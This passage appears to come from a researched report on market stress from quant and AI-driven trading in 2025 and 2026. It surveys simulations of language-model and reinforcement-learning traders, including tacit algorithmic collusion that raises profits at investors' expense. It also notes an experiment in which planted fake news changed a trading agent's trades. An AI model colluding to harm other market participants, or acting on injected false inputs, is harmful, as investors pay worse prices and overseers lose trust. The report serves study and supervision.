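
A slower version followed in the summer of 2025. Quantitative funds that both own and short US shares lost an estimated 4.2% between the start of June and late July, while US shares rose by about 8%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) by MSCI, which sells indexes and risk models. The loss averaged about 0.11% per trading day, too little to trigger most daily loss limits.

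Shares that many investors had shorted did unusually well, and profitable companies did badly. Quantitative funds often own profitable companies and short weak ones. In July the funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions, Goldman told Reuters (*Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years*, 2025). A fund closes a short position by buying the share, which pushes up the price for every other fund that is short.

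MSCI also found that the combined effect of risks was larger than standard models predict. For example, if heavily shorted shares gain 2% more than others and very volatile shares gain 1% more, a standard model predicts an extra 3% for a share that is both. If the share actually gains an extra 5%, the other 2 percentage points come from the combination, and a fund that is short such shares loses more than it would expect from its risk report. Among the fifth of US shares that were most heavily shorted, almost half were also very volatile, so many funds were probably exposed.

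Specific returns on shares in crowded groups became less correlated over the same weeks, which MSCI takes as a sign that funds were closing similar positions. This is plausible but not proven, since MSCI did not have the funds' holdings, and it sells measures of crowding. Its reading is supported by Morgan Stanley's estimate that funds won back around 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

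Stock pickers gained nearly 1.5% in July, helped by crowded positions in large companies that kept rising, according to Hedgeweek's *Stock-pickers outperform in July as quants stumble and multi-strats hold steady*. Crowded positions like these are profitable while money flows in. Stock pickers also outperformed quantitative funds in October 2025, on a smaller scale. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds* reported that quantitative funds lost 1.7% in part of that month, while stock pickers roughly broke even.

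### People and models lose together in 2026

In 2026 stock pickers stopped escaping. The figures below are Goldman Sachs estimates of average returns, which Mackenzie and Cooper, in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, and Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reported for 2026:

| Period | Quantitative funds | Stock pickers |
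|---|---|---|
| June 1 to late July 2025 | −4.2% | No similar loss |
| October 2025, part of the month | −1.7% | About 0% |
| June 22 to about July 8, 2026 | About −3.1% | −2.2% |
| October 2026 | −3.6% | −3.5% |

October 2026 was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.87%. Funds that aim to be independent of the market lost 2.48%, their worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*.

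Most of the losses came from one popular bet, on chipmakers, data-center companies and other shares expected to gain from AI. Hedge funds of all kinds had bought these shares, and many sold them at once after a high US inflation figure. In five trading days in October, they sold as much of a Goldman basket of AI shares as they had bought, on balance, since early 2025, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Stock pickers, quantitative funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day between the pandemic and the end of 2025, but they did so on three days in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

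November was worse. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) links that fall to the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections and what they might mean for AI and data centers. In the week to November 20, the Nasdaq Composite fell 10%, Nvidia fell 23%, and hedge funds lost more than 3% on average, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Investors had real news to react to, so forced selling does not explain the whole fall.

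Some of the selling did follow automatically from the fall, though. Volatility-control funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more, usually by a rule like this:

share of the fund in equities = target volatility ÷ recent volatility

A fund that targets 10% volatility must cut its equities from 80% of its money to 50% when the market's recent volatility rises from 12.5% to 20%. It must sell even if prices have risen and it hasn't borrowed anything. These funds sold about $400 billion of equities between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Goldman expected trend-followers to sell another $68 billion in a week.

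Spread over about 29 trading days, $400 billion is roughly $14 billion a day, or about 1.5% of the daily value of US share trading in August. The comparison is rough because the funds also trade futures and foreign shares. Such a small fraction could still matter because it was all selling and probably came in bursts after the most volatile days.

### Separating automation from leverage and crowding

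Khandani and Lo's simulation runs the same trading rule in different years, so automation alone can't explain differences in its results. The strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, but it had its worst week nine years later. The difference was the amount of money and borrowing behind similar strategies.

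People can produce the same result without any model. Bill Hwang's private investment firm, Archegos, held huge leveraged positions in a few companies he had chosen himself. When some of those companies' shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash. Banks rushed to sell the shares they held against its bets and lost more than $10 billion between them. Stock pickers focused on Asia were down an average of 18.6% over the first 28 days of July 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman*. That is several times any monthly average in the table above.

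Not all quantitative funds lost money in October 2026, and a fund's holdings affected its results far more than whether a computer had chosen them. Renaissance Technologies, one of the best-known quantitative firms, gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, while Value Aligned Research Advisors, which focuses on AI investments, lost 33%. A year earlier, one of Renaissance's funds reportedly lost about 15% in the first ten days of October.

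Automation still contributes in three ways that are hard to blame on borrowing. First, it can make positions more alike, because models trained on the same prices and accounts tend to find the same patterns. This best explains why August 2007 and July 2025 hurt quantitative funds and largely spared stock pickers, and shared AI models could make the problem worse. Second, fixed rules, such as those of volatility-control funds, leave nobody to decide to wait when the market falls, although waiting is sometimes a mistake. Third, programs can turn a shortage of buyers into a crash within minutes, as in 2010, or a simple fault into a huge loss, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

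The other episodes were slow enough for people to intervene. The losses of 2007 took three days, and those of 2025 about two months. Many managers cut positions, which in 2007 locked in losses for those who sold before Friday. Their earlier decision about how much to borrow mattered more. With the same trading program but leverage of 2 instead of 8, the simulated strategy would have ended that week in 2007 down about 1.2% instead of 7.4%.

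## Whether learning systems herd or collude

In August 2007, quantitative funds lost money together because they had separately built similar models. Machine learning could produce such overlaps in a new way, because funds that train on the same data or rent the same language model may unknowingly make the same trades, which is one form of herding. Learning also creates a risk of a kind of collusion, in which programs that adjust to their own profits come to compete less because each earns more when they all do. Researchers have produced both in simulated markets, but nobody appears to have documented either among AI systems in a real securities market.

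### Many funds, few models

A market can cope with many foolish traders if their mistakes are independent, because one trader's mistaken sale often offsets another's mistaken purchase. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that mistakes don't offset each other this way when traders run the same underlying model and share its errors.

Imagine 100 funds of equal size, each of which sells shares by mistake on 5% of days. If funds that rent the same model always make the same decision, the number of separate models determines how often many funds sell at once:

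| Separate models behind the 100 funds | Days when at least 20 funds sell | Days when at least 50 funds sell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 10 million | Practically never |
| 20 | 1.6% | Practically never |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1%, or once in three to four years |
| 1 | 5% | 5%, or about once a month |

An average of five funds sell each day in every row, so a supervisor examining the funds one at a time could not tell a market with 100 models from a market with one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in November, saying that autonomous systems could put pressure on markets even if each one did what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter.

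Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler, later chairman of the SEC, and Lily Bailey expected its wide adoption to make the financial system more uniform, as firms came to depend on the same data and similar model designs. They thought existing rules, written for older techniques, would probably fall short.

Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Financial Policy Committee, described how firms that start with different models might still converge. In his University of Exeter speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined a program called "Val" that estimates what assets are worth. In his scenario, investors move their money to the traders with the best results, so traders who can't match Val lose their funding and leave. Once developers agree on the best design, nobody has a reason to pay for a different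 one. Returns shrink as more money goes into the same trades, and firms borrow more to keep returns up. Hall, who started trading in the 1990s, compared this to the years before Long-Term Capital Management's near-collapse in 1998.

He also worried about abrupt errors. Researchers had shown in 2014 that a change too small for a person to see could make an image recognition program label a panda as a gibbon with great confidence. A tiny change in prices might turn a "buy" into a "strong sell" in the same way, and a manager couldn't easily tell whether the model had made a mistake or detected something important.

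Someone could also cause such errors deliberately. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which 69% of the fake news items researchers generated reached a trading agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. If many funds used that agent, one fake story could affect all of them.

Hall expected more herding but called this an intuition, and he thought new AI models might make markets more diverse at first. Shared data alone may not lead funds to make the same trades. In the test by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, conventional models with identical inputs earned very different returns. The argument for herding is stronger for funds that rent the same finished model than for funds that train their own on similar data.

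### Language models in simulated markets

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which every trader can be a language model. The market has an order book, and its shares pay uncertain dividends. In each round, the agents receive prices, dividends and other market information, then return a valuation, a price target and a list of orders. A program handles the agents in random order so that none is always first. In one example, an agent instructed to speculate divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% and valued the share at $28. The price was $29, so it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

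The agents had written instructions to act as value investors, trend-followers, market makers or traders who bet against the trend. They kept to these roles even when doing so lost them money, so the mix of roles largely determined how the market behaved. Prices could move towards the share's value, but some mixes produced bubbles or slow reactions to news.

In such a market, the people who write the instructions can cause herding. If a broker gave every customer an agent with the same trend-following prompt, the agents would probably buy and sell together. Lopez-Lira warns that a shared underlying model could have a similar effect. The study shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is when thousands of customers write their own prompts.

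Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested a narrower kind of herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. In this task, traders act one after another, each with a private hint about whether an asset is valuable or worthless.

Suppose the asset is worth either 100 or 0, and each hint is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, because the purchase suggests that the trader's hint pointed to 100. If the second trader's hint points to 0, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. Buying only because the first trader bought would be herding, and would lose money on average.

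The models made more rational decisions than the professionals and relied mostly on their own hints. Instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when following others was the profitable choice. This is reasonable evidence that language models don't blindly copy a crowd. But each model in the experiment had its own hint, whereas funds that used the same model to read the same news would in effect share one. The experiment therefore can't rule out the kind of herding that worried Gensler, Bailey and Hall.

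*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices usually stayed close to the asset's fundamental value when LLM agents traded in a type of market where human participants often produce bubbles and crashes. This happened both when every agent ran the same model and when different models competed. The agents also ended with more similar amounts of money than people do, which suggests that they used more similar strategies. A market of such agents could be stable as long as their shared view of the asset's value was right.

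Other experiments found less calm. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a well-known laboratory market with six agents and 50 periods, in which traders' forecasts help set the price. In a simple version of such a market, the rule is:

price = (average forecast of the next price + dividend) ÷ (1 + interest rate)

With a dividend of $3 and an interest rate of 5%, the price is $60 if everyone forecasts $60. If everyone forecasts $70, the price is $69.52, so a mistake that all the agents share nearly comes true. Different language models behaved very differently in this setting. *Machine Spirits* suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because they included too few kinds of agent. Variety therefore doesn't always protect a market, which may become less stable when someone adds a model that chases trends.

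### Learning by trial and error

A language model brings what it absorbed from text to its first trade. A program trained by reinforcement learning can start with almost no knowledge and learn from its own profits and losses. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every possible action. Each entry estimates what an action is worth in that state, including the profits it leads to later. After each action, the program updates one entry:

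new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

The number α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profits count. If the old estimate is 100, α is 0.1, the trade earns 8, ρ is 0.95 and the best estimate in the next state is 100, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 95) = 100.3.

The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks one at random to test whether another action would be better, but does so less and less often as training continues.

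This can leave the program with a lasting bias. Suppose it can withdraw $100 from a fund for certain or stay, with a 90% chance of receiving $120 and a 10% chance of receiving nothing. Staying is worth $108 on average. If the program's estimate is correct and α is 0.1, one bad outcome lowers it to 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 0 = $97.20. That is less than $100, so the program withdraws from then on. Because it gets no new results from staying, its estimate remains too low unless random choices to stay correct it. A good outcome does less harm, because it raises the estimate to $109.20 and the program keeps staying until further results correct the error. Economists call this the "hot stove effect", after the tendency to avoid anything that has once caused a burn.

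### Two kinds of AI in a run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank (ECB), compares Q-learning programs with language models on the choice mutual fund investors face between redeeming their shares early and staying until the fund's investment matures. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell hard-to-sell assets, which hurts those who stay, so the incentive to leave grows as others leave.

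If the investment is weak, everyone should redeem, and if it is strong, everyone should stay. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. An investor who expects the others to stay should stay too, and one who expects a run should join it. The two kinds of AI responded differently:

| Situation | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Investment clearly weak or strong, no risk of default | All redeem or all stay, as theory predicts | The same |
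| Investment in the middle range | Act together, switching from staying to redeeming at one sharp threshold | Disagree about what others will do, so only some redeem |
| Risk of default added | Redeem too often, even when staying would pay more | Hardly change |
| Each investor has slightly different information | Some keep redeeming, more than is efficient | Agree on a threshold close to the theoretical one |

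The default risk in the third row doesn't change the average return from staying, so in theory it shouldn't affect the decision to stay. Anand and colleagues attribute the programs' withdrawals to the hot stove effect. The language models avoided this error because they calculated expected returns instead of learning from repeated losses.

The second row fits poorly with the simplest argument about shared models. Language models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do. These differences made a complete run less likely in the middle range but also made the outcome harder to predict.

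### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In the Federal Reserve experiment, the price already reflected what earlier traders knew, so a model could do well by working out one value and trusting its own hint. In the ECB game, a model could not calculate the right choice in the middle range this way, because that choice depended on guesses about other investors.

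Q-learning programs that experience similar losses can become overcautious in the same way. Language models can avoid that error by reasoning, but they may share other errors learned from their training text. Experiments that provide all the relevant facts in the prompt are unlikely to reveal these errors. A more demanding test would give many agents the same ambiguous news story, vary how many underlying models they use, and count how often they sell together.

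Central banks are preparing something close to that. The Bank of England's tests of AI in trading will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its main experiment with other authorities is the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026). Central banks own the BIS. Germany's Bundesbank is also a partner in the project.

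Project Logos will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, whether the agents amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. The BIS plans to produce a prototype and a report. It listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. Business Quarter's article in late November didn't mention any.

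### Two traders who hold back

Hall's second imaginary program, "Flo", studies other traders instead of companies. It might learn that it earns more by cooperating with similar programs, or by worsening a market shock. According to the one-sentence summary of *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall returned to these dangers in November 2026 and also warned of a threat to liquidity provision.

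In his 2024 speech, Hall relied on an early version of a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

- a few informed speculators, who know what the asset will turn out to be worth;
- noise traders, who buy and sell at random;
- investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is low;
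- a market maker, who sees only the combined orders of the first two groups and sets the price.

A new asset trades in each period, and its value becomes known when the period ends. Each speculator wants to buy the asset if it is undervalued, but buying raises the price for itself and its rivals.

Let two speculators know that an asset with an expected value of $50 is really worth $51, and let each 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent. Leaving random orders aside, these are the possible results:

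| | Shares bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 and 33,333 | $50.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 25,000 and 25,000 | $50.50 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| A breaks ranks | 37,500 and 25,000 | $50.63 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its order alone. In the second, which a cartel would choose, both earn 12.5% more than under competition, but each could earn still more by increasing its order alone, as A does in the third row. People would normally talk to each other to sustain such an arrangement. Dou and colleagues asked whether programs could sustain one without communicating.

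Q-learning programs replaced the speculators, with two programs in the main simulations. Each program receives only the current asset's value and the previous asset's price and value. With 10 possible values for each asset, 31 possible prices and 15 possible order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. The programs can't send messages, have no information about who else is trading and have no instruction to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competition would require, and earned more as a result. They did this in one of two ways, depending on the market.

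### Punishment through prices

The first route works when speculators can infer from prices what others have done. In the example, A's extra purchases push the price 12.5 cents above what B would expect if both held back. B can respond by competing in the following periods. A gains $1,563 by breaking ranks, but each period of competition costs it $1,389 compared with holding back. With ρ set to 0.95, as in the study, two such periods cost A $2,573 in present value, so breaking ranks is unprofitable if B is sure to notice. Economists described this kind of arrangement, called a price-trigger strategy, decades ago.

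The punishment emerges from training without anyone programming it. At first, the programs often choose order sizes at random, and large orders do well against such rivals. Once all the programs place large orders, profits fall to the competitive level. Occasional experiments then reveal that smaller orders earn more in periods that follow a moderate price move. The programs therefore place smaller orders after moderate moves, which keeps the next move moderate. After a strong move, large orders still have the highest estimated profit, so all the programs place them. This has the effect of a punishment, although each program is only choosing the order size it estimates will earn the most.

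Random trading can hide the fact that a speculator has broken an arrangement. Dou and colleagues used a quiet setting and a noisy one. In the example's terms, noise traders would typically move the price by about 0.02 cents in the quiet setting and 20 cents in the noisy one, so A's extra 12.5 cents would be obvious in the first and easy to miss in the second. Price triggers also fail if few investors ignore news. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and prices no longer reveal who has broken the arrangement.

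### A shared mistake

The programs still earned more than competitive profits in many markets where punishment couldn't work, because of the same learning bias that caused needless withdrawals in the ECB game. If random buyers push the price of the $51 asset to $51.30, a program that bought 33,333 shares at that price loses about $10,000, while one that bought 25,000 loses $7,500. Large orders therefore produce the worst losses. A program that sharply lowers its estimate of a large order's profit after such a loss may never try one again, even if large orders are more profitable on average.

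One overcautious program would lose business to its rivals, but when all the programs make the same mistake, they buy less, keep the price lower and share a higher profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the first route "artificial intelligence".

More random trading weakens collusion through punishment but strengthens collusion through bias. When the programs place more value on future profits, collusion through punishment gets stronger, while collusion through bias changes little. Having more speculators weakens both.

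In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues also report that the extra profit comes mainly from investors who ignore news when price triggers are at work, and mainly from noise traders when the learning bias is. In real markets, investors who ignore news might include a pension fund that buys options to protect itself against a fall, and noise traders might include a fund that must sell because its clients want cash.

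### Effects on liquidity and prices

Collusion by either route made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In the two-speculator example, the price ends 33 cents below the asset's value if the speculators compete and 50 cents below it if they form a full cartel. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with the variance of random ones. If the speculators cut their orders by a quarter, as in the example, this measure falls by 44%.

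The simulated programs often stopped somewhere between competition and a cartel. The study places them on a scale:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A profit of $12,000 in the example would score (12,000 − 11,111) ÷ (12,500 − 11,111) = 0.64. Hall reported that profits in some settings of the 2024 version were almost as high as a full cartel's.

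Market makers may learn similar behavior. Lopez-Lira cites work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market makers that used Q-learning charged more than their costs justified. Their markups rose when adverse selection costs fell, although under competition lower costs should benefit the people who trade with them.

These harms would be hard to see from outside because investors would pay slightly more on ordinary days, without a crash or a faulty order to alert a supervisor. Lower profits could also discourage research, the effect Weller looked for in real prices.

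### How far the simulations apply

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the study by Dou and colleagues rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection matters legally because US antitrust enforcement looks for communication or signs of a shared purpose. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, and acknowledge that earlier researchers might not apply the word to the second route. The choice of word does not change how much a pension fund loses when it gets a worse price.

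The small number of traders in the simulations is a more serious limitation. Collusion weakened as speculators were added, and hundreds of quantitative funds trade shares in large US companies. Collusion is more plausible where only a few firms have good information, such as in options on a smaller company.

The simulated speculators also know exactly what each asset is worth and learn within one period whether the price was right. A fund that holds shares for a month has only a weak forecast, and can't tell whether a surprising price came from a rival's order or from news it missed. Dou and colleagues suggest that their model best fits options and futures close to expiry, whose final value soon becomes known.

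In each simulation, the programs trained until every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods in total. At one trade per second during US trading hours, that would take about 3.4 to 8,500 years, and nobody would let a program make random trades with real money for that long.

The researchers reply that firms train programs in simulations before using them, and their own experiments took at most six hours each on 400 processor cores. This answers the objection about time, but the programs in the study learned against each other. A fund that trains its program alone has to simulate its rivals, and strategies that work against simulated traders may fail against real ones. The results would apply to real markets more easily if several funds bought trained programs from one supplier.

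The main simulations also gave every program the same learning method and settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary, and the July version includes tests with different values of α. In March they argued that firms would avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them and the shared profits would disappear. This is hard to believe, because firms in this industry have competed for decades on speed and better models. A firm that discovered its program was too cautious would probably put fixing it ahead of protecting the industry's profits.

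Newer methods may not solve the problem. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes studies of programs that set prices for goods and cites a 2026 result in which a modern method reached above-competitive prices after much shorter training than Q-learning needs. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models that set prices also learned to collude. But traders mostly have to infer what rivals are doing, whereas sellers of goods can see each other's prices.

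The systems in the language-model experiments keep changing. Lopez-Lira's results date from April 2025 or earlier. Newer models may calculate values more accurately, which would reduce some errors, but they may also agree with each other more often.

Evidence from live markets is scarce partly because few firms use these systems to trade. In a survey of trading firms, which Hall cited in 2024, the Dutch regulator found that machine learning was common but mostly meant simple statistical models of the order book. Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank took the same view of generative and agentic AI in its April 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

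Some reinforcement learning is already in use. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. They also report that Gensler, when he was SEC chairman, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but they give no data to support this.

### What trading records could reveal

Human collusion has shown up in market data. In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Government investigators later found recordings of traders pressing others to keep to the convention. Programs that had learned the same habit might leave the same pattern in their quotes, but investigators would have no such recordings to use as evidence.

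A common way to measure herding is to compare the proportion of funds buying a particular share with the average across all shares. If funds are buyers in half of their trades overall, but 70 of the 100 funds trading one share are buying it, the gap is 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, which leaves 16 as a sign of herding. This method doesn't explain why the funds traded alike. They may have copied each other, used the same model or all reacted sensibly to good news.

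To separate these causes, a supervisor would need to know which model each fund used. Funds that share a model should trade more alike than funds that don't, even when both groups see the same news. An update to the shared model would be a good test. If the trades of all the funds using it changed direction the next morning while other funds' trades did not, the model would be the most likely cause. The Consolidated Audit Trail can link orders to accounts, but it was not designed to record which version of a language model proposed each order.

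Collusion is harder to recognise, because a program that holds back to keep profits high looks much like one that splits a large order to reduce its costs. Price triggers should at least leave a distinctive sequence. After an unusually strong price move, several firms would trade aggressively at the same time, then return to small orders, with no news to explain either change. The learning bias would produce no such bursts, so an investigator would need the program's forecasts as well as its orders to see whether it regularly passed up trades it expected to be profitable.

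An investigator with access to the program could also experiment on a copy. Researchers studying programs that price goods force one program to cut its price and watch whether the others retaliate. An investigator could show a trading program the same asset value twice, once after a moderate price move and once after a strong one. A much larger order after the strong move would suggest a price trigger. To test for the learning bias, the investigator could make the copy place large orders thousands of times in a simulation and compare the average profit with the program's own estimate.

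Tests like these need records that few researchers collect. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds, including time-stamped inputs, the model's version and settings, its memory, and the reason for each order. The studies they reviewed recorded the agent's own explanation most often and a rerun on identical inputs least often. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. An agent's explanation would do little to help detect collusion, since a program that has learned to avoid large orders may offer no explanation except that small ones have worked better.
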